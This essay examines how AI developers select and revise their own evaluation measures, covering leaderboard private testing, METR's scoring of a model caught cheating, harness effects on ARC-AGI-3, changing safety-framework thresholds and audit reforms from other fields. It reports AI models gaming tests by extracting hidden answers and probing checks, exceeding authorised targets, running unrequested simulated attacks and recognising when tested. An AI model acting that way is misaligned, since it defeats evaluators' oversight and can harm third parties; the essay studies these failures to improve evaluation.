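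The newer White House AI memos are more concrete, but a later president can withdraw them. The institutions that support them are also fragile. A federal unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists, and the government's AI Safety Institute, renamed in 2025, has narrowed its focus largely to national security and foreign models.

Ho and colleagues answer the charge that these laws produce "compliance theater" by calling them scaffolding. They argue that whether the laws work depends on specific outcomes, independent access to data and consequences for failure. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because existing law mostly leaves those parts out. Their evidence shows that agencies have the authority to evaluate AI well, but not that having this authority leads them to do it.

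The model also applies to private developers only when the government is the customer. Under a companion memo on procurement, a company that sells to a federal agency cannot use the contract to stop the agency from testing a high-stakes system. Other buyers have to negotiate their own right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that nearly signed a licence for a new AI platform that barred it from any "test or review" of the product. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

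## What AI developers reported when the measure was theirs to choose

Most of the evidence on how AI developers choose their own measures comes from tests that no law required, because the legal duties are still new. It does not yet show how developers respond to a mandate, which could change their behaviour in either direction. Penalties give a developer more reason to choose an easy test, but they also make it riskier to misstate the result.

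### Twenty-seven private models and one published score

Chatbot Arena is a website that became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, which gives each chatbot a strength. A chatbot of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. On the site's scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

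Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested unreleased models on the site under code names, then published only the one they preferred. To count the private models, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private models on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Meta had 43 including the leaderboard for questions about images, and no academic laboratory had any.

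The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta, which had 27 private models, then published one that ranked second. That model was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower when the site added it.

Outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained by choosing, because the scores of the other models are private. Singh and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation, in which picking the best of 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the company where many of them worked, without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

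The site's operators, now called Arena, objected to both. They argued that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. (A summary box in the paper still gives an older, larger estimate of 100 points from ten variants.) They also argued that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margin of error. This is correct but doesn't help the operators much, because if the margin is about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average, by the same arithmetic as for the hospital that reports its best result.

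Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new visitors vote. That estimate includes only the gain from luck, while the simulated 50 points also include real differences between the variants, so both figures could be roughly right. Arena regards the real differences as a benefit. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the operators called private testing a legitimate way to find the version people like best.

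That defence works if the ranking is supposed to measure what visitors like. But many readers took it as a guide to general ability, and a developer with 27 attempts can find the version that best suits Arena's visitors without making a better model. The timing also favours the developer, because a score raised by luck falls only after the launch, when most of the press coverage has already appeared.

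Arena's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this reply because it skipped the main problem, that the developer can decide what to release after seeing the scores. Arena later promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, was also keeping a public log of its changes of method (LMArena, 2025).

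Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also denied that the policy was secret, noting that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could apply.

The paper's most quoted figure, a gain of 112%, comes from an experiment on training data, not from choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. They compared each copy with a Meta model on 500 difficult questions from the site, using another AI model as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons and the copy with the most won 49.9%, which is 112% more. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly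 lower than the one with none (65.9% against 66.5%).

Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show a 112% gain on the leaderboard, though it does show that a developer can improve on one test without improving in general. Developers whose models take part in more contests are in a much better position to do this, because some questions recur. OpenAI and Google models had each taken part in about a fifth of all contests, and 7.3% of the questions that visitors asked in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

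### A task horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Even with one model and one set of tests, the result depends on how the evaluator scores it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it estimates a model succeeds half the time. It gives the model over 100 coding tasks, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article by the news site Transformer. The length of a task is roughly how long it takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon means the model has an even chance on a task that would take a person ten hours, not that the model can work for ten hours.

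In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three different rules for handling these attempts.

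| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for something other than the skill being measured. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

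A developer would prefer the 270-hour figure when selling Sol and the 11.3-hour figure when arguing that Sol was too weak to be dangerous. Hospitals and schools want high scores, but an AI company may want a high score on its product page and a low one in its safety report. A developer can therefore get a favourable safety result just by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so even a careful test may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

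METR published all three figures but relied on other evidence for its general conclusion. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the developer's settings

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number that people needed. The model plays through a program called a harness, which shows it each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

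GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is deliberately simple and works the same way for every company's model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees attributed this score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. They switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, which let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

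ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on non-public games at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of those levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

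OpenAI reasonably argues that a test should use a product as customers do. ARC Prize also reasonably argues that a shared harness allows fair comparisons between companies, and that a truly general intelligence should manage with simple notes. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

OpenAI gave only the 99.9% figure in the introduction to its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did so too. The two figures came from different harnesses, so the comparison overstated the improvement. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI did not need to make up a number, because it could choose from twelve that a legitimate test had produced.

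### Three companies' pass marks for AI research

A safety framework has to define when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Most of these companies' frameworks include a threshold for the ability to do AI research, because a model with that ability might help produce more dangerous models faster than anyone could make them safe.

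The table compares Anthropic's marks with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Framework | A model crosses the mark if it can |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 (lower mark) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (only mark) | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one |
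| OpenAI, "High" | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Do research better than human scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

None of these marks is a test score, so each company must also choose something it can measure. The marks are also not comparable across companies. A model that tripled the speed of AI progress would cross Anthropic's current mark, a doubling, but could remain below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase.

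The companies also disagree about which dangers to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Both may have had good reasons, but readers cannot tell from these documents which company's models are more manipulative.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic (2026) still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the two documents can diverge. According to Williams and Freund, the company removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the voluntary policy in February 2026. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three, so a framework written to comply with the law has to address them. This is one of the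 few visible effects of a legal duty so far, and it affects the construct, not the measure or the pass mark.

### When the test ran out

Anthropic used to have a fairly simple way to show that a model had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research. It gave the model a set of programming and research tasks, each with a cutoff score. A model that scored well below the cutoffs could not plausibly replace a researcher, but one that reached them might or might not be able to, because the tasks are shorter and tidier than a researcher's job.

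Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, roughly reached the scores. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model explains that the company instead relied mainly on staff members' impressions and an internal survey, and concluded that the model had not crossed the mark. A few days later, in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this kind of judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

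The survey had 16 respondents. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. The survey's title named the safety level that the company hoped to rule out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

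Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had changed their minds on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR during the review.

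METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the unwelcome answers would bias a survey even if everyone behaved honestly. Other employees probably misread the question and gave a reassuring answer by mistake, and nobody asked them to reconsider.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that report. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

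A staff survey is an odd way to make a decision with large commercial consequences, since the respondents work for the company that would lose from an unfavourable answer. Still, Anthropic said openly that its tests had stopped being useful, which allowed METR and others to criticise what replaced them. It also wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy would have required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

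### What happened to the marks afterwards

Two weeks after that admission, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with one. Williams and Freund point out that the new threshold, a doubling of AI progress, is how Anthropic had previously defined the higher of the two. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, which it was struggling to show its models had not reached. Its promise to make a detailed case for a model's safety once the model reached that threshold became a recommendation for the whole industry.

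In April the company clarified that doubling requires AI abilities as a whole to advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The distinction matters for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of that model's system card, Anthropic put the productivity gain at about four times but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It argued that a gain in productivity does not produce an equal gain in progress, that it could trace recent advances to human researchers, and that some early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up. These arguments are sensible, but Anthropic controls the data on its own research, and outsiders would find it hard to check any of them.

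There is also a good case for the new threshold. METR's review criticised Anthropic for assuming that only full automation of research would be dangerous, since a model that ran all the experiments while people set the direction could speed up progress enormously. A threshold based on the speed of progress addresses that criticism. It is closer than the old one to what it is meant to measure, and also harder for a model to reach.

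Anthropic's thresholds for weapons changed in a similar way. In 2026 the company began to distinguish between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). In May it revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, describes the old version as concerning help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new threshold, a model would have to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold. Two months later Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2.

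The company had already loosened other requirements. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released its first model under that standard.

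Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave its own incentives as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. German banks faced the same kind of incentive when a higher estimate of risk meant holding more capital. Anthropic removed much of the consequence of crossing a threshold, including the implied promise to pause, and undertook to publish regular risk reports instead. Williams and Freund think this is better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured, but they warn that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework".

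### Reviews that the developer can block

METR's reviews are the most detailed outside check on these reports, but METR works under conditions set by the developers. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of its risk report, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the same right over an earlier METR evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says neither company changed METR's conclusions, and that it understood OpenAI would check only for confidential information. It also says nobody should mistake its work on Sol for formal oversight.

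A developer's right to veto a review can produce the same bias as private testing on a leaderboard, because the public sees only the reviews that the developer allowed. Anthropic's agreement reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, readers would have known that one was missing and could have assumed the worst.

Anthropic also saw a draft and planned to revise its report in response. METR then published a version of its review that took the expected changes into account and left out two of its original criticisms. This is a good way to correct errors. METR lists the differences in an appendix, but a reader who sees only the later version gets a slightly better impression of the original report than it deserved.

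### Findings that cost the developer something

Developers have published several results that hurt them, which a company that only ever gamed its tests would not do. In mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that a new model might be close to or over a threshold for helping people make weapons. None of them had proved this, but all three added safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, such as biologists.

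In September 2026 OpenAI went further and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework and one no model had received before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its training in August while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI designed those tests itself and could have released the model without telling anyone about them.

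Developers also make smaller choices that count against them. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and, for dangerous abilities, often reports the highest score among them. A high score on these tests suggests a more dangerous model, so this choice makes the model look worse, whereas picking the highest score for a leaderboard makes it look better. The company also lowered three of Opus 4.6's published benchmark scores, each by less than half a percentage point, after it found more cases of cheating.

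These findings are strong evidence against the view that self-testing is a sham, but they have limits. A Critical rating for hacking also advertises the model's capabilities, and OpenAI began selling Astra two days after announcing it. Both of OpenAI's decisions also came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. Regulators and customers were then watching closely, so hiding another problem would have been riskier than usual.

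OpenAI also responded to the break-in by building a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different test on a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

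The institute's test therefore reverses OpenAI's ranking of the two models. The results are compatible, because the tasks were different and a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Gaming or honest revision

Developers have to revise their measures. Some of the tests that Anthropic used as limits in 2024 and 2025 were too easy for its models by 2026, and a company that refused to change its framework would be measuring the wrong thing. A changed pass mark is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and the circumstances of the change are better evidence.

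Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research when it was close to being unable to say that its models were below it. The timing looks bad, as it did when the Environmental Protection Agency stopped reporting its clean-up figures after they fell. But the company had been warning since its previous model that the threshold was becoming hard to judge, and it had already promised extra reports because of this.

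Anthropic was open about the change, which counts in its favour, though it doesn't show that the new standard is as strict as the old one. The company publishes every version of its policy, and for half of them it also publishes a copy with the changes marked. Oklahoma's education officials, by contrast, announced higher reading scores without mentioning that they had lowered the pass mark.

The direction of the changes is more informative, since honest corrections should tighten some requirements and loosen others. Anthropic has added thresholds, including one in 2025 for help to state weapons programmes, and has started to report on models it uses only internally. But when it has changed an existing threshold or deadline, the new version has usually been easier to meet. These are a handful of changes at one company, several of them from a single rewrite, so they are much weaker evidence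 than a pattern across many American states.

The most useful evidence would be a result under both the old threshold and the new one, like Oregon's two graduation rates for the same pupils. A developer could provide this by stating whether each new model would have crossed the threshold the company just replaced. Anthropic nearly did this when it concluded that Opus 5 is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers", but the old threshold was about entry-level researchers, whom a model could replace much sooner.

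It would also help if developers stated in advance what result would change their minds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a standard outsiders could not check. The scores set for Opus 4.6 were much easier to check, because everyone could see when the model had reached them. For the staff survey, Anthropic did not say how many of the 16 respondents would have had to answer differently for the model to cross the threshold.

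California's law addresses part of this problem. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to report how its current models would have done under the old version.

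## Ways to limit the choice of measure, and what they cost

Under California's law, a developer can choose a new threshold first but must justify it afterward. Medical researchers work under a stricter rule and must name their measure before they have any results.

### Naming the measure in advance

A trial of a heart drug can count deaths, heart attacks or strokes, or it can record blood pressure or artery width. Researchers who choose a measure after the trial can pick whichever one improved. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state in advance a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment.

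Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were preregistered, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were preregistered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

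Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every trial in their sample moved to registration at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so a shift towards comparing new treatments with existing ones is unlikely to explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add.

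Their list of trials suggests a further reason. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials judged the treatment by a proxy such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing heart attacks. The number of trials that found fewer deaths also fell, from five to at most one, even though researchers have little room to choose how they count deaths. Registration therefore probably explains only part of the overall fall. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug.

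Researchers also depart from what they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the published articles omitted 354 specified outcomes and added 357 others without disclosing the additions. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

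These counts include minor outcomes, but researchers also change the primary one. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials, or 33%. Another 166 trials were impossible to check because the researchers had registered them after finishing or had not clearly described the primary outcome. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 studies, found discrepancies in a median of 31% of trials.

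Registering measures in advance takes little effort and lets outsiders count how many were later switched. But this limits switching only if someone does the count and a journal or regulator acts on it.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to define their metrics before testing, but it doesn't require them to file those metrics. A registry would add a public, dated record of the tests, the cut-off scores and the rules for awkward cases, such as how to count a model's attempts to cheat. Developers would still make all five choices but could no longer quietly revise them afterwards. A developer could still run a test privately and register it after seeing the result. Developers would also need a way to replace broken tests, so the registry would have to accept amendments with reasons, and a developer could use one to disguise a switch to a more favourable test.

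### Reporting every measure tried

A regulator can let a party try many measures if the party discloses all of them and meets a higher pass mark. The hospital in the earlier example has a true quality of 70, which should fail, and its measures have errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. If it uses one measure, a pass mark of 76.6 (1.64 standard deviations above 70) gives it a 5% chance of passing. If it uses ten independent measures and needs to pass only one, its chance rises to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To bring that back to 5%, the regulator has to cut the chance of a lucky pass on each measure to about 0.5%, which means raising the pass mark to 80.3 (2.57 standard deviations above 70).

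The correction is fair to the public but makes poor use of the ten scores. A better hospital, with a true quality of 74, would pass 26% of the time on one measure with the lower mark and 45% of the time on the best of ten with the higher mark. If the regulator averaged all ten scores instead, the errors would largely cancel. A pass mark of 72.1 would then stop the hospital at 70 in 95% of cases, and the hospital at 74 would pass 94% of the time. Averaging makes sense only if all ten measures assess the same thing, since a hospital could otherwise offset dangerous care with fast care.

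Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so a regulator could require every result and judge the model by the highest score. But if each of ten tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless model will set off at least one 40% of the time, and its developer may have to pay for safeguards it doesn't need. The cut-off of 2.57 would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also miss more models that are dangerous.

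This arithmetic depends on knowing the true number of tests. A drug company can't easily hide a large trial, because it needs patients, hospitals and ethics committees, but an AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers. Outsiders could count Meta's 27 private models only because another organisation's website hosted them. A duty to report every test therefore does little unless somebody can inspect the developer's records.

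### A shared core with room for additions

In the late 1990s the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, began requiring hospitals to report on their performance but let them choose among measures offered by many competing vendors. The results were not comparable between hospitals. In 2002 it introduced standard "core measures" for a few conditions, including heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals could still choose which conditions to report on, but they had to use the standard measures for those conditions.

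Scott Williams and colleagues at the Joint Commission described the first two years in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. Across more than 3,000 hospitals, performance improved significantly on 15 of 18 measures and did not worsen significantly on any. Hospitals that started lowest usually improved most, partly because unusually low scores tend to rise anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the shared measures contributed.

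The benefit to patients was less clear. Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow (2006), in *JAMA*, found that 30-day death rates differed by only about 0.6 percentage points between hospitals at the 25th and 75th percentiles on the heart attack measures. One pneumonia measure also did some harm. It rewarded hospitals for giving antibiotics within four hours of a patient's arrival, which gave doctors a reason to prescribe them before knowing whether the patient had pneumonia. The deadline was later relaxed and the measure eventually dropped.

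In 2010 the Joint Commission's president, Mark Chassin, and his colleagues judged that six of its 28 core measures were not good enough for holding hospitals to account. One was whether heart failure patients received written instructions when they left, which staff could record without explaining anything to the patient. Using the same measures in every hospital let researchers find the bad ones, but it also gave all the hospitals a reason to follow those measures until the Joint Commission corrected them.

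For AI, a shared core would mean that an outside body runs a short set of tests on every large model, while developers add whatever tests suit their own products. American schools have had a similar system, with state tests alongside the national NAEP test. The outside body would choose the measure and the conditions for the core, and could also set a pass mark. The UK's AI Security Institute already has some of the skills this needs, and its test of GPT-6 Astra reversed the ranking in OpenAI's own test. Besides running the tests, the body would need to hire staff whom the companies also want and get early access to unreleased models.

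### Evaluators that the firm does not choose or pay

A better measure is not much use if the person applying it wants to please the firm. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, where the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples.

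The system already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. This suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants came under new rules:

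1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

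The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system. About 56% of the colleges' readings there were within the legal limit, while the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, as the ambulance response times did just under eight minutes. About 37% of them fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of the colleges' readings.

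The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which left a gap of roughly five percentage points. Better auditors do not explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The estimate partly reflects a few extreme readings among plants not under the new rules, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

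Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say which mattered most. One clue that pay mattered is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a high fee without rechecks would leave an auditor free to take a side payment from the plant. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015.

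The reform was cheap. It raised the audit fee by about 21,000 rupees (roughly $400) per plant per year, and added the cost of the rechecks and of running the pool. But its success depended on conditions that AI testing mostly lacks. The law had already named the pollutants and their limits, so an honest auditor had something definite to report. The regulator punished bad results, and there were 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful.

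Assigning an evaluator would stop an AI developer from choosing its own, but the developer would keep the other four choices and could still write an easy test. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so a lottery among them would not achieve much, and several depend on developers for access. Central payment and surprise rechecks would be easier to copy. A second team could repeat one test in five, as the colleges did, provided the developer had kept the exact model version and settings.

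### Secret tests and expiry dates

An outside body can also keep its questions secret, but this protection wears off as the evaluator reveals tasks. Truong and colleagues, who propose this approach, give a formula for the loss. Suppose N kinds of task matter to society, and the developer knows about all of them and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. Once the evaluator has revealed m tasks, the shortfall from training for the test is at most 4 × B × m/(m + N), where B is the largest possible gap between two models on one task.

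This guarantee is worthless once m passes a third of N, because the limit then exceeds B. If 400 tasks matter, the guarantee lasts three rounds when the evaluator reveals 40 tasks per round and thirteen when the evaluator reveals 10. But if a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average will typically be off by about 4.5 points on 40 tasks and about 9.4 on 10. The formula gives an upper limit on the harm, so a real developer may exploit the test more slowly.

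The evaluator therefore has to keep writing new tasks. Regulators could also give each test an expiry date, after which a pass doesn't count until somebody has checked that the test still works. But when a test changes, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 60 on the new version is better than one that scored 70 on the old one unless the evaluator runs both versions on some of the same models. Regulators should require this overlap.

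With secret tests, the developer no longer chooses the measure or the test conditions, and usually doesn't choose the evaluator either. But a developer that fails a test it can't see can't show that the questions were wrong.

### Comparing results with what happened later

Researchers exposed the German banks' low risk estimates by counting defaults. A similar check for AI would compare a developer's claims before release with how people used the model afterwards. A developer that reported strong protection against hackers, for example, would have to publish how often it later caught people using the model for hacking.

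This would leave all the choices with the developer but make flattering ones riskier. It suits harms that are frequent enough to count, but it would not help much with catastrophes. If a model had a 1% chance each year of contributing to one, there would be a 90% chance of seeing nothing in ten years, and the developer's record would look perfect. The data are also poor so far. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a March 2026 US government report which found that methods for monitoring AI after release were still underdeveloped.

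### The case against fixing the measure

Gasser and his co-authors think regulators should rely much less on fixed metrics. They argue that, under Goodhart's law, every AI benchmark becomes less useful as a measure once people target it, and that the same happens to any harder benchmark that replaces it. They suggest that regulators instead set rules for how safety decisions are made and reviewed, and who takes part. For example, if a platform used AI to keep users engaged, its engineers would meet regularly with independent researchers and affected users to ask who was being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

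One proposal is to use several measures that can be checked against one another, with no overall score to hide the trade-offs. Every major evaluation framework would have an expiry date, and regulators would study why a measure had failed before replacing it. Warning signs include a sudden rush of near-perfect scores and benchmark gains that don't show up in ordinary use.

They overstate one part of the argument when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while taking it. A model does not normally learn from a test unless its developer trains it on the results or on similar questions, so people are still involved and rules can still apply to them. The rest of the diagnosis fits the evidence, including Anthropic's outgrown research tests and Coglianese's examples of firms that meet only the letter of a performance standard.

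A measure that lawmakers fix too early can also test for the wrong thing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses a widely reported exercise in which students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest viruses that could cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers. A law that adopted the exercise as its test would have flagged models for repeating what is on Wikipedia, when the useful measure is how much a model adds to what people can already find.

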